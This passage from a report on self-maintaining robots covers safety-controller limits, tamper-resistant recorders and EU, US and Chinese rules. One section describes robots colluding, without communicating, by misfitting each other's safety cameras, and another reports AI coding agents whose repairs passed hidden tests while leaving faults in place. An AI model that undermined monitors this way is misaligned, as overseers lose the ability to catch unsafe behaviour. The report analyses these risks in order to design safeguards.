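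For the warehouse robot, a slow test with an empty gripper can measure the new arm's length but can't show whether the brake can stop the arm at full speed with a heavy box. The safety controller should start with cautious limits and relax them only for conditions it has tested. It could start with the speed limit for the longest arm that the robot's connector accepts. If that arm is 1.2 m long, a robot with the ordinary 0.8 m arm would be limited to 0.53 m/s instead of 0.8 m/s until the test was complete. A designer could make that limit permanent to avoid relying on length measurements, but the ordinary arm would then always be a third slower.

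### Robots that service one another's monitors

Robots that maintain one another's monitors could undermine oversight together without communicating. Suppose two robots fit each other's head cameras, and a badly aimed camera leads to fewer safety stops. If people score the robots on how many boxes the fleet moves, each raises its own score by fitting the other's camera badly. If people score them separately, a robot benefits only when the other fits its camera badly too. But two copies of the same software are likely to make the same choice in the same situation, so both could fit the cameras badly without any agreement.

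There appears to be no public record of working robots doing this. An honest mistake that they all share seems a more immediate danger. Experiments on software repair show how such a mistake can go unnoticed. *RoboDx* (Dan, 2026) gave AI coding agents faulty navigation software for a simulated robot and tested each repair by having the robot drive missions the agents had not seen.

In one case the software had two faults. The steering was ten times too weak, and a line that capped the speed command was missing, so the robot no longer slowed down while turning. The missing cap alone caused no failures, the weak steering alone made the robot fail 6 of the 21 hidden missions, and both faults together made it fail 16. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 corrected the steering but did not restore the speed cap, and the robot then passed every mission.

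Repairs often passed all the checks but left a fault in place. On 50 tasks with two faults, Opus 5.5 produced 49 passing repairs, but only 17 of them removed both faults. OpenAI's GPT 6.1 removed both in 25 of its 49 passing repairs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 26 of 48. These totals don't show whether the models left the same faults behind. But the hidden missions could not reveal any of the remaining faults, so switching the repair model would not make up for the weak test.

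More than half of the faults that Opus 5.5 missed were understandable, because they were settings whose correct values the documentation didn't give. When the documentation described the correct form of each faulty setting, Opus 5.5 removed both faults in 14 of 19 successful repairs. People who let robots service monitors should therefore write down the correct value of every limit somewhere the robots can read but not change.

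Dan explains that speed caps, timeouts and safety stops do nothing until something else fails, so watching a robot work normally is a poor way to check them. After one robot has serviced another's safety controller, someone should test the limits directly, for example by commanding a joint to exceed its speed limit in an empty area and confirming that the controller stops it. The robot that did the repair should not decide whether the test succeeded.

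Shared flaws also reduce the value of having several repairers. Turyshev calculates that if each of four maintenance robots is available 95% of the time, and any two are enough for an important repair, the fleet can do the repair 99.95% of the time. A one-in-1,000 chance of a fault that disables all four reduces this to less than 99.9%. Adding more robots of the same model would hardly help, because the shared fault would disable them too.

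Turyshev recommends differences in design, such as separate power supplies and recovery firmware, along with simple mechanical aids like rails and tow points that work without power. In the warehouse, a fixed arm from another manufacturer, with a simple program and its own update key, could service the recorders and safety controllers. The warehouse would have to buy and maintain a second kind of machine, and robots would have to queue for it. If the arm broke down, people would have to repair it, because letting the warehouse robots do so would give them access to the arm.

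## What laws and standards require

No law appears to have been written specifically for robots that maintain themselves. The closest is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), better known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a directive from 2006 and takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Its safety requirements cover changes to a machine's software and machines with "self-evolving behaviour". After that date, anyone who sells a robot in the EU like the one in the warehouse will have to comply.

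The regulation exempts machines designed for temporary research use in laboratories, machines for military use, and machines for nuclear sites if compliance could undermine nuclear safety. Columbia's Truss Links would probably be exempt, and so might some of the robots that Shi proposes for nuclear disposal sites.

### Limits that the robot may not change

Section 1.1.9 of the regulation's Annex III covers "protection against corruption", where corruption means accidental or deliberate interference with a machine. The manufacturer must identify and adequately protect the software and data that the machine needs to meet the safety requirements. It must also protect hardware that gives access to this software, and ensure that connecting another device does not create a danger. On the warehouse robot, these duties would cover the safety controller's firmware, its speed limits and the port used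 for updates.

Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by "third parties". This wording doesn't clearly cover the robot's own planning software, which would not normally count as a third party, but another rule in the same section does. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could be dangerous, even while the machine is learning. The warehouse robot could therefore develop a better grip, but it couldn't raise its own speed limit or understate the length of its arm to the safety controller.

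Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within their defined task and movement space, record data on safety-related decisions, and be correctable at all times. Forced recovery would be a good way to meet the last requirement. But the regulation sets no method or time limit for correction, so a manufacturer might argue that a technician with a laptop is enough.

Before selling the machine, the manufacturer also has to assess any foreseeable hazards from the way its behaviour is meant to evolve. If the robot writes its own software, the manufacturer could use a Simplex design and assess the safe region and the trusted controller instead of every program.

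The regulation's 38 general definitions do not include "self-evolving behaviour". A planning program that the robot rewrites every night surely qualifies. It is less clear whether the term covers a neural network that detects people and never changes after the factory trains it. The answer affects cost as well as record-keeping, because an independent body has to assess safety components whose self-evolving behaviour relies on machine learning.

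Other provisions are written as if people will do the maintenance. The regulation defines an operator as a person who installs, adjusts, cleans or repairs the machine, among other jobs. It requires fixed guards that open only with tools, but these do little to keep out a robot that has the tools. If a machine has to run with a protective device disabled, dangerous movements must normally stop unless someone keeps a control pressed. When a robot calibrates its own new joint, nobody is there to press the control. The regulation allows other measures that create a safe zone for the work, so the manufacturer might have the robot calibrate itself in a fenced, empty bay.

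Under one older-looking rule, if fitting a part wrongly could be dangerous, the design should make the mistake impossible where it can. This rule suits self-maintenance well because a joint module that fits only one way round protects people whether a technician or a robot installs it.

### Records and retention periods

The regulation contains several record-keeping duties, with different retention periods.

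| What the machine must record or report | For how long | Example on the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions in its software or settings, and in hardware that gives access to critical software | Section 1.1.9 sets no period | A new grip program or an opened service port |
| Versions of safety software uploaded after sale, and data about interventions | Five years after the upload | Every firmware version that the safety controller has had |
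| Safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines | One year after collection | Why the safety controller did or didn't stop the arms |
| The installed software it needs to operate safely | Available at all times | The current list of versions |

None of these duties explicitly requires a separate recorder. A program on the main computer could keep the version list and the record of decisions and still satisfy the wording.

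The duty to collect evidence of interventions comes closest to requiring a recorder that the main computer can't alter, because it covers both legitimate and illegitimate interventions. If the main computer keeps the only log, software that takes over that computer can delete the evidence of the intrusion. The regulation demands protection only for software and data that are critical for compliance, and a manufacturer might argue that the log isn't critical. But because the regulation requires the log, an authority could reasonably treat it as critical and expect a recorder or some other protection that the main computer can't bypass.

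At the logging rates assumed earlier, one robot would produce about 63 gigabytes of decision records in a year. If the camera frames behind each decision also count as records, they could add nearly a terabyte, and deleting ordinary frames after a few days to protect workers' privacy might break the one-year retention rule. The regulation doesn't specify which data a decision record must contain, so manufacturers will need guidance.

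The five-year and one-year records are kept only to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so the regulation gives an injured worker no direct right to see them.

### A standard for protection against corruption

Manufacturers can show that they meet EU safety requirements by following harmonised standards, which the EU lists in its Official Journal. Authorities then presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. Intertek's *Why does presumption of conformity matter* (2026) warns that most machinery standards do not yet cover section 1.1.9. A new standard, EN 50742, is meant to cover it.

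IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* reported in October 2026 that EN 50742 had reached its final vote. The draft standard requires logs that people can read. A manufacturer that uses a binary format must document it well enough for others to write a converter. Where digital recording isn't reasonably possible, manufacturers may rely on physical evidence such as a broken seal, although the tests at Los Alamos are a reason to use seals only with careful inspection.

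The December 2025 draft of EN 50742, CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), has separate clauses on how long to store logs and how to protect them. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* summarises the draft as requiring protection of logs and measures against tampering. The standard may therefore come closer than the regulation to requiring a protected recorder.

The manufacturer decides how much protection each safety function needs by considering how exposed the machine is, how capable an attacker might be and how much time the attacker would have. IBF Solutions describes four levels, from 0 for completely isolated networks to 3 for a highly likely attack. A warehouse robot with no internet connection might rate low on this scale, even though its main computer is always connected to the safety controller and would have unlimited time to attack it. The assessment would be more useful if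 the manufacturer counted the main computer as a possible attacker.

The European Commission also planned to publish a guide to the regulation by January 2027. Stein and Sonnenburg (2025) report in *Combating vulnerabilities with standards* that one of the five groups writing the guide was to cover protection against corruption.

### The Digital Omnibus and the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets detailed requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. It originally applied these directly to AI that performs a safety function in a machine, if the machine needed an independent assessment. The manufacturer would also have had to comply with the Machinery Regulation.

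The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, changed this by moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Product laws in Section A apply alongside the Act's high-risk requirements, while laws in Section B are supposed to incorporate similar requirements themselves.

The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, as well as its rules on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Parliament and member state governments have two months to object, and either can extend this by another two. The Commission would therefore have to finish by early April 2028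 to allow for all four months.

The reason for the change, according to EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, is that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments for an AI safety component under the AI Act and for the whole machine under the Machinery Regulation. The stated aim is to reorganise the duties without removing them, but EUROGIP cautions that the result depends on what the Commission writes.

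Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani (2026) present the European Trade Union Confederation's objection in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake doesn't engage. The driver stops just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, and that nobody knows how completely its protections will carry over. Manufacturers may rely on AI Act standards in the meantime, but a standard can't create a duty that isn't in the law.

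The wait until August 2028 is a weaker part of their case. The same Omnibus sets that date for high-risk AI in products that remain in Section A, so the rules for machinery would apply no later unless the Commission is late. Ståhl and Romani also write that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations, which understates its rules on self-evolving machines. Those rules might require a record of the forklift's decision. But they might not apply if the AI never changed after it left the factory, and even if they did, the driver couldn't demand the record. The unions have a stronger case for requesting a guarantee about the content of the new rules.

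Another concern is the definition of a safety component. Under the Omnibus, an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI meant solely for convenience, automation or better performance doesn't count. A robot maker could describe a camera system as a way to guide the robot's hands, even if the robot would often hit people without it. Authorities should therefore compare the stated purpose with what the safety controller relies on.

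Some robots remain directly under the AI Act's high-risk rules. A surgical robot's AI may be covered because medical devices are still in Section A. A warehouse robot could also be covered if, for example, its AI evaluated the performance of the workers around it. These systems must record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and their providers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as evaluating workers and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. They don't require a recorder that the AI can't reach, but the draft standard on record-keeping, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, includes a clause on protecting logs.

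### Security updates

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that connect to a network, including robots. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws, and they must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about one.

A manufacturer has to provide security updates for as long as people can be expected to use the product, with a minimum of five years unless its expected life is shorter. Each update must remain available for at least ten years, or until the end of the support period if that is later. If a robot has five years of support, an update from its fifth year has to stay available until its fifteenth, so the robot could reinstall it after a repair. But nobody would have to fix a new flaw discovered in the sixth year. A robot that customers can expect to use for 12 years should therefore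 get more than five years of support.

The act requires automatic updates where appropriate, and users must be able to turn them off or postpone them. According to its introductory text, automatic updates may not suit industrial sites, where an update could interrupt work. These provisions seem consistent with having the warehouse robot wait to install a signed update until its arms are empty and a person has approved it. Manufacturers must also offer security fixes separately from new features where technically feasible, so that a warehouse doesn't have to accept a new planning program to repair its safety controller.

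Products must also record relevant internal activity, such as changes to data or functions, but users must be able to opt out. The opt-out makes sense for a household device whose records might reveal private habits. On a robot, the main computer must not be able to trigger the opt-out by itself.

### Industrial robots and humanoids

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including tools, fences and other equipment. The 2025 edition sets more explicit requirements for safety functions and incorporates earlier guidance on people and robots working in a shared space. It also covers cybersecurity where an intrusion could affect safety. The standard does not cover robots used in outer space or medicine, so robots in orbital data centres would need other rules.

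Companies follow ISO standards voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them, but following a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is a recognised way to show that a product meets the law. After the EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public must be able to see certain harmonised standards for free, ISO and its electrical counterpart IEC sued over free access. IBF Solutions reports that the lawsuit is blocking the listing of their standards, which would presumably include the European edition of ISO 10218. A manufacturer can still follow the new edition, but until it is listed, the manufacturer has to show in another way that it meets the law.

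Humanoids don't fit easily into this standard, because cutting the power can make a balancing robot fall on someone. In 2025 ISO began work on ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial mobile robots that must balance actively, whether on legs or wheels. If a humanoid replaced its own leg, a stop that was safe with the old leg might tip it over with the new one. ISO 25785-1 would be a good place to require a stopping test after such a repair.

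### The United States and China

OSHA has no standard specifically for robots. US employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm, and they must follow machine-guarding rules. Another rule requires workers to isolate a machine from its power and lock it off before most servicing. This rule protects employees, so it would apply to a technician helping the warehouse robot but not to the robot itself.

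In 2025 the US robotics industry adopted the new ISO 10218 as a national standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06. The standard is voluntary, although OSHA can use such standards as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard. The US appears to have no federal equivalent of the EU's five-year record of safety software.

China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. This probably covers a warehouse's fleet server, but the law was not written to ensure that logs can explain a robot's movements. China's national safety standards for industrial robots follow older editions of ISO 10218. The industry ministry's 2023 guidance on humanoids calls for work on safety and standards, but it is a development policy and sets no detailed requirements for a robot's recorder.

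The EU rules on records of software changes are therefore the strictest of the three. A company selling the same robot in all three places may find it simplest to fit every unit with a recorder that meets the EU rules.

### The right to repair

The strongest laws on owners' right to repair so far mostly concern products other than robots, which limits any conflict with sealed recorders and checks on new parts. An EU directive on repair, which aims to promote more sustainable consumption according to EUbusiness' *EU Directive on repair of goods* (2026), has applied since 31 July 2026. It gives consumers rights over listed products such as washing machines and phones, but the list does not include warehouse robots. Manufacturers of listed products may not use software or hardware to obstruct repair without a legitimate and objective reason.

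In the United States, Oregon passed the first state law against parts pairing in 2024, which mainly covers consumer electronics. Colorado gave farmers a right to repair their equipment in 2023. Federal copyright law restricts bypassing software locks. In 2024, US officials exempted repairs to kitchen equipment used in shops and restaurants but rejected a broader exemption for industrial machines.

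Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given users of connected products, including businesses, the right to access the data their machines generate and share it with an independent repairer. Manufacturers and users can agree to restrict access or sharing if it would undermine legal security requirements and seriously endanger people. An owner could therefore let a workshop read a robot joint's temperature history without giving it the key that signs the log.

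The Machinery Regulation gives original parts an advantage. It exempts a replacement safety component if it is identical to the original and supplied by the machine's manufacturer. An independent company selling a person-detecting camera as a safety component has to show that the camera complies. This requirement is reasonable for a part that protects people, but it makes it harder for independent companies to compete.

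Owners also take on responsibility if they change a robot too much. If a warehouse fits an arm that the manufacturer never planned for, and the robot needs extra measures to stay stable, this may count as a substantial modification. Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the legal duties of a manufacturer. The regulation applies this to people and companies, so a robot that fitted such an arm by itself couldn't take on those duties. They would probably fall to the company that allowed the change.

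None of this requires that only the maker be able to repair the robot. Section 1.1.9 requires evidence of legitimate interventions as well as illegitimate ones, so it allows for authorised repairs. It doesn't specify whether the manufacturer or the owner decides which repairs are legitimate. The warehouse and the robot's maker would benefit from settling that in their contract before the robot first fits a camera made by another company.
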